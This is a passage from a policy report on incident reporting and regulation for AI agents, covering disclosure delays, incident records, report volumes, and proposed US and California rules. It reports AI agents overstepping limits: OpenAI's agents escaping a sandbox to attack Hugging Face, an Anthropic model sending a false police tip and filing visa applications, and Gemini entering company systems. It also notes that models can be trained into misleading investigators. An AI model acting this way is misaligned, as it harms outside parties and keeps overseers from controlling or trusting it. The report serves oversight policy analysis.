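Several developers took months to disclose what their agents had done. The table shows the time from each event to the first notice to the public or the affected organisation. The exception is Hugging Face, where the table shows the time to OpenAI's statement.

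| Case | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 July; OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July | 10 days | Arnold and Llerena for the disclosure |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July; the department learned of this in early October | 72 days | Parnes; Hoefer for the months |
| An incident involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June; disclosure came on 10 September | 84 days | Parnes |
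| Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies | About four months | Parnes |
| An Anthropic model submitted US visa applications in May and August; Anthropic disclosed them in October | Four to five months for those in May, one to two for those in August | Hoefer |

Parnes is an executive at a security company, which has an interest in drawing attention to slow disclosure. Hoefer's account supports the Philadelphia figure, but the Medicare and Gemini figures are less certain. The table also cannot show a typical delay, because it leaves out incidents that companies have not disclosed or not yet noticed.

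The Philadelphia case shows why a shorter legal deadline might achieve little. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the 72 days had passed before the company knew about the incident. California's and New York's deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A 72-hour limit might have shortened the delay by some days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip.

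OpenAI's delay was short partly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. A police department that receives a tip through an ordinary form is much less likely to discover that an AI model sent it.

### Reports from the whole supply chain

In their October memo on New York's act, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. One reason is that developers of open-weight models cannot see what happens after somebody downloads them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading program, or worm, that adapted its strategy from one device to the next. A law that relies on the model's developer to discover incidents would be of little use against such a worm.

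The same problem exists on a small scale at the kitchen firm. The supplier sees two payments of €340. The firm can see both tool calls and the invoice, but not why the model misread it. If the model runs on the AI company's servers, that company may have records of the prompts and outputs, but it doesn't know the bill had already been paid. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer has no records.

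A workable system would therefore have to move information in both directions. The firm should tell the AI company that the model misreads a certain kind of invoice, and the AI company should warn other customers if it finds the fault is common. Contracts could require this before any law does. Participants in a NIST workshop in May called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A bank or government department could negotiate such terms more easily than the kitchen firm.

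Matias and Zhang also warn that any transparency effort is unreliable because no standards exist for AI incidents. They published their summary on 12 October, four days before the federal agencies defined control incidents and near-misses. Those definitions supply some of the missing standards, but companies still lack a common report format and an agreed method of analysing what went wrong.

### What an incident file should contain

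The four items on the state reporting forms would not explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a fuller approach. It divides possible causes into the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as a prompt injection; and its "cognition", such as a misunderstood request. An investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to tell these causes apart. Some of this would go in the report, and developers and deployers would keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

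For the duplicate payment, the kitchen firm's file might contain the following:

- the manager's request and the agent's standing instructions
- the versions of the model and scaffold
- the memory entries that the scaffold retrieved
- both tool calls, with the payment tool's replies
- the invoice and the record of the earlier payment
- the times when the agent paid, somebody noticed and the firm told the supplier

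The firm should save these records immediately because an agent's memory can change in the next session. The firm may also be unable to reproduce the mistake later because, as participants in the NIST workshop noted, AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

An incident at a frontier developer would need more explanation. Arnold and Llerena list facts that were missing from the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts had put pressure on the agents, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted OpenAI. The August investigation, which OpenAI had agreed to, provided some of the answers. The state acts would not have required OpenAI to provide most of those answers.

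A full record of an incident can still be misleading. Matias and Zhang argue that developers' training methods can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. An agent's explanation of a payment is therefore weaker evidence than the bank's record of it.

### Too many reports

Wider reporting duties could produce more reports than anyone can read. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, about 63 in every 100,000 runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million such tasks a day would have to examine about 630 events daily, not counting near-misses.

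Apollo Research's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that a narrow definition of an incident misses threats, a wide one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one wastes time that an attacker could use. It therefore proposes linking reports to a safety case about national security. Providers would write this case before deploying a frontier system, then notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened one of its claims. The agency could investigate the incident and require other providers to strengthen their security.

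This way, reporting doesn't have to wait for harm. For example, finding a saved card in the agent's browser would weaken the claim in the kitchen firm's safety case that the agent can pay only through the payment tool, even if the agent had never used the card. The disadvantage is that a company with vague claims would have less to report.

For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and would let companies combine and anonymise them. If an incident is still under way, a company could send a simple notice first and the details afterwards. Periodic reports seem a better way to handle near-misses than a 72-hour deadline for each. A regulator could learn from a monthly count that agents often try to bypass payment limits, without reading 630 files a day. It could then request the full records for a small sample.

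### Lawsuits, secrecy and protection for reporters

A candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards failed. As Hoefer points out, the same information could help other developers prevent an incident and help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers advise companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the results. This advice makes sense for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could keep the most useful findings from everyone else.

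Companies can also avoid reports by not looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to make it less rigorous. They also expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that do not. Anthropic's recent conduct is a partial counterexample. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that Anthropic had no published framework for reporting serious incidents, though the company did publish reports on misuse of its models. A year later, Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

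Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of honest reporting by barring the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting plaintiffs prove the same facts in other ways. Full immunity would go too far, since a careless company could escape liability by reporting the incident. New York exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this does not protect a developer from a lawsuit.

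Employees need a different kind of protection because they may want to report what their employer wants to hide. California's act protects certain employees of frontier developers whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and exempts their reports from public-records requests. New York's act has no section on employees' reports, although other laws may protect employees who make them. California's provisions would not cover the kitchen firm's developer even if the firm were in California, because the firm has not trained a frontier model.

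Confidentiality makes reports easier to obtain but can keep them from people who could use them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what developers report about internal use of their models, since the federal government has more expertise in national security. In New York, the office that receives incident reports may choose to pass them to other government bodies. If a report reveals a flaw in widely used software, the companies that run it need a warning, which can leave out the developer's name and its agents' transcripts.

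The public will receive only anonymised summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due a year later. Few companies train frontier models, so a detailed description of one incident could identify the developer. Officials may therefore have to leave out the details most useful to other developers.

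## Should rules attach to the model, the agent or the company?

Most of the duties described so far attach to a model, to a system in use or to a company above a certain size. Lawmakers who want to close the gaps have to decide which of these three kinds of duty to extend. Their choice determines who must write the reports and pay the fines, and which agents no one is legally responsible for.

Early papers on agents divided responsibility among several parties. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI gave separate tasks to the model's developer, the system's deployer and the user, and wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compared agents with employees and other people who act for someone else. He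 argued that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement employers use to manage such people might not work on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret, and he called for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability. Since then, people have argued mostly about who should bear the main responsibility.

### Regulating the model

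Only a few organisations can train the most capable models, and a change to one model reaches every agent built on it. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If one of those developers halved the rate at which its model follows planted instructions, ten thousand firms might benefit without doing anything, whereas a rule for agents would need all of them to act to get the same result. Dangerous knowledge also comes mainly from the model. A scaffold can give a model the time and tools to write an exploit, but connecting a model to a mailbox won't supply the knowledge needed to hack.

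*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why training computation looked like a good trigger for such rules. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials can track which companies are attempting it. They can also use these inputs to roughly predict how capable the model will be. Both advantages shrink as developers gain more capability from post-training or from letting a finished model work longer on each task.

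### Regulating the agent

A model takes the same computation to train whether it later answers questions or pays bills. Autonomy, tools and setting determine how much harm a mistake can do, which is why Matias and Zhang want risk criteria to include them. The agent's builder and deployer choose most of these factors. A rule that binds only the model's developer can't require a customer to use a confirmation policy like the one that prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions.

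The deployer can also often act fastest. The kitchen firm's developer could disconnect the payment tool in a minute, while the AI company may not know the tool exists.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Such a law might apply to a company because of how much it spends on AI. It could then cover how the company trains, tests, protects and uses everything it makes, including models it never sells.

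The attack on Hugging Face is a good example of what such a law could cover. OpenAI's decisions to connect its agents to one software store and to let a suspicious run continue were about how to run the company. A model's test scores would not have revealed them, and a customer-protection rule would not have applied because no customer was using the agents.

However, the value of a company-level duty depends on what it requires. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. That is a reason not to let companies write their own rules, but it doesn't weaken the case for regulating at the company level. One alternative, set out in Lawfare, is a self-regulatory organisation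 whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. A company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body or be stifled by it.

### Relying on existing law

A fourth view is that the law already covers agents. The European Commission takes a limited form of this view, saying the AI Act's definitions are broad enough. In the United States, contract law, negligence and consumer protection apply to a company whatever software it uses. If the purchasing agent pays a €340 bill that was already settled, the firm can ask for the money back, and neither side needs a legal definition of an agent to work out who owes what.

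CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he wins, existing law will have made a company liable for an agent that no customer ever used. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and it depends on the defendant being able to pay.

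### Three agents under each kind of rule

To compare the four views, the table applies each one to the kitchen firm's purchasing agent, a powerful agent that a laboratory uses only internally, and an agent that a student builds at home on an openly released model.

| Rule attaches to | Purchasing agent | Laboratory's internal agent | Student's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI company reports on the model; nobody reports on the payment tool | The laboratory must assess the model, but any duty that starts at release never begins | The model's developer reports at release if the model is above the threshold; the student owes nothing |
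| The agent | The kitchen firm describes and tests its agent | The laboratory is both builder and deployer, so it owes everything, provided the rule covers internal use | The student owes everything |
| The company | The AI company, if it is large; the kitchen firm owes nothing | The laboratory, if it is large, for all its conduct | The model's developer, if it is large; the student owes nothing |
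| Nothing new | The firm answers for breached contracts and careless harm | The laboratory answers for damage to outsiders | The student answers for damage, if the victim can find him |

For the purchasing agent, only an agent-level rule would produce a record of the mailbox, the memory and the approval limit. It is less clear whether the law should require one. The firm bears most of the loss when its agent overpays, so it already has a reason to test the payment tool. The case for a legal duty is stronger when the likely victim is someone outside the firm, such as a customer whose details the agent emails to the wrong person. That customer did not choose the agent and can't inspect its settings.

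A laboratory's own agent is the best case for company-level rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in regulation. However, a rule for large companies needs a definition of "large", and the pending American proposals define it differently. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spends $400 million a year on AI and has earned $60 million over three years. The main US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would treat it as a large developer, but Anthropic's proposed rules would not cover it. If another laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year but stops training at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Anthropic's rules would cover it and the House bill would not.

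The student's agent is the hardest to regulate. Suppose he downloads an open-weight model, connects it to his email and browser, and has it bargain for bicycle parts. The model's developer can't see what the agent does and can't take the model back. The EU AI Act's duties for deployers cover only professional use, so they would not apply to him. An agent-level law could cover him, but an authority would have no practical way of knowing that his agent exists.

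Lawmakers therefore have more influence before an open model is released than after. The parliamentary committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" as another gap. If the model is too small to meet any threshold, nobody has to assess it before release, and only general law applies if the student's agent cheats or harasses a seller. A company that hosts models for customers could also have duties, but if the student runs the model on his own computer, there is no host.

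### Objections and replies

"Agent" may be too vague for a statute because the word has no settled definition. A legislator could instead regulate what software can do without a person's approval, such as paying money or deleting records. This would also cover a fixed script that files expense claims, which might be acceptable, since a script that pays a bill twice costs as much as an agent that does. A greater difficulty is that a firm could escape the rule by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously. The rule would have to specify what counts as approval, and at least state that silence does not.

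**Small deployers would bear much of the cost.** If a report costs €6,000 to prepare, a firm with 30 employees pays €200 per employee and a firm with 12,000 pays 50 cents. Exemptions would make more sense if lawmakers based them on an agent's permissions rather than a firm's size, because a firm of two can give an agent access to 100,000 people's records. A firm whose payment tool enforces a low daily limit could publish a single page, while one that wanted higher limits would have to provide test results. Vendors could also fill in most of the report for products they sell to many customers.

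**The rules could soon be out of date**, most obviously those based on computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability halves each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 3 × 10²⁵ in two years, so it would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ while being just as dangerous. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets them only raise it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the basis for its draft bill, anticipates that dangerous models may need less computation in future. It proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and possibly adopting a threshold based on capabilities. Rules for agents would last longer if they referred to actions such as payments and deletions rather than particular protocols.

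**Layered duties could duplicate one another.** If the AI company and the kitchen firm both had to describe the model, one would repeat the other's work. They can avoid this by each reporting only what they control. A company that makes both the model and the agent could publish one document, as OpenAI did when it added an appendix on dots to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI now supports a layered approach to security. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Regulators would still duplicate some work, though. In the EU, one authority supervises the purchasing agent and another supervises its model.

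### Bills in Congress

The proposals in Washington differ on what to regulate. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and other accounts of the individual bills.

| Proposal | Main object | Who would have duties or liability |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model and company | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders |
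| Anthropic's draft bill | Company, with a computation threshold | Large developers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Model | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Agent | Agents' operators and developers, after a hacking incident |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agent | NIST, which would have to write standards for organisations that use agents |
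| AI AGENT Act | Agent | Major online platforms, and agents' providers |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would cover companies that train a model above the threshold, and their duties would depend on company size. All of them would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

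The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a laboratory would not have to publish a transparency report on an agent it uses only internally. The laboratory's framework must still explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

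Two of the bill's definitions would cover agents better than the state laws do. A federal official, rather than the company, would set the criteria for when a model counts as "substantially modified". The bill's examples include adding a new feature and releasing a model's weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An AI company that gave its chatbot a payment tool would therefore have to consider whether it owed a new report. So would the company that released the student's model, if that model was above the threshold. The bill also counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", but OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable.

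The kitchen firm would have no duties under this bill. States could still regulate it, because the bill preserves their rules for deployers and users. It bars them only from adding duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. This might cause disputes about companies that are both developers and deployers. If a state required every deployed agent to keep a log of its tool calls, OpenAI could argue that for ChatGPT Agent this was in effect a new duty on a developer.

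The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

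Even people who want federal rules have disagreed about how far those rules should override state law. Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have left many state laws on AI products in place, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state law made it harmful on balance.

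Anthropic's proposed rules come closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's position. They would cover companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have AI revenue above $500 million a year or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Every six months, whether or not they had released a model, these companies would publish a risk report on all the models they serve to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The reports would deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, so they would not need to cover a model's tendency to misread invoices.

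Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the private draft that Anthropic has since shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft still goes further than the framework OpenAI published in June, under which an evaluator could not stop a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because a law modelled on its current practice would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that publishes little.

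The AI Incident Reporting Act has the clearest model-level design. It would give developers of models the Commerce Department selects seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department could update the list of models without new legislation. But a deployer that noticed a problem first would have no duty to report it.

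The agent-level bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, are narrower and would let victims sue over hacking by agents. If an American version of the kitchen firm's agent broke into a supplier's system, the supplier might have a claim against both the firm and the AI company. The sponsors evidently think existing law gives victims too little. As Crowell & Moring describe them, neither bill would require the firm to test its agent beforehand, although the firm might do so to avoid being sued.

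Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about access and competition. It would let verified agents use major online platforms and require those agents to act in consumers' interests and protect sensitive data. Warner released it as a discussion draft on 29 June, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). It could reduce gatekeeping by platforms, but its focus on consumers may leave out an agent that buys hinges for a business.

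No bill in the table would require an ordinary deployer to publish a report on its agent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a partial explanation. It compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. Large developers already publish frameworks and system cards that a law can build on, but most deployers publish nothing similar.

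### California's recommendations

California may act sooner than Congress. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The announcement refers to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the duties would fall on major developers of advanced models. Under either description, the duties should not apply to a kitchen firm.

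The recommendations combine company and model rules. The company would have to disclose how much computation it uses to automate AI development and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These company rules would cover much of what a laboratory does with its internal agents. The shutdown power would apply to a model, which officials could order halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it.

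A halt would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. For an open-weight model, it might stop further downloads but would not disable the student's copy. CalMatters says developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A strict reading of this requirement could prevent the release of any large open model, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators should state whether they intend that result.

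None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). SB 813, which Newsom has already signed, could eventually matter more for deployed agents because it sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems as well as models. A company that sells purchasing agents might one day hire such an organisation to examine the whole product.

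### The White House accord

Federal policy currently relies on a voluntary company-level agreement with no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the signatories promised to oversee their own conduct. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

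The accord has somewhat changed how laboratories treat their internal agents. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and cites its commitments under the accord as one reason. The evaluators can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Such access might have revealed the agents' message board well before the attack in July.

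But OpenAI chose these evaluators and can choose others next time. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. California's experts suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead. The accord also does not bind developers that have not signed it, so the student could build his agent on one of their models.
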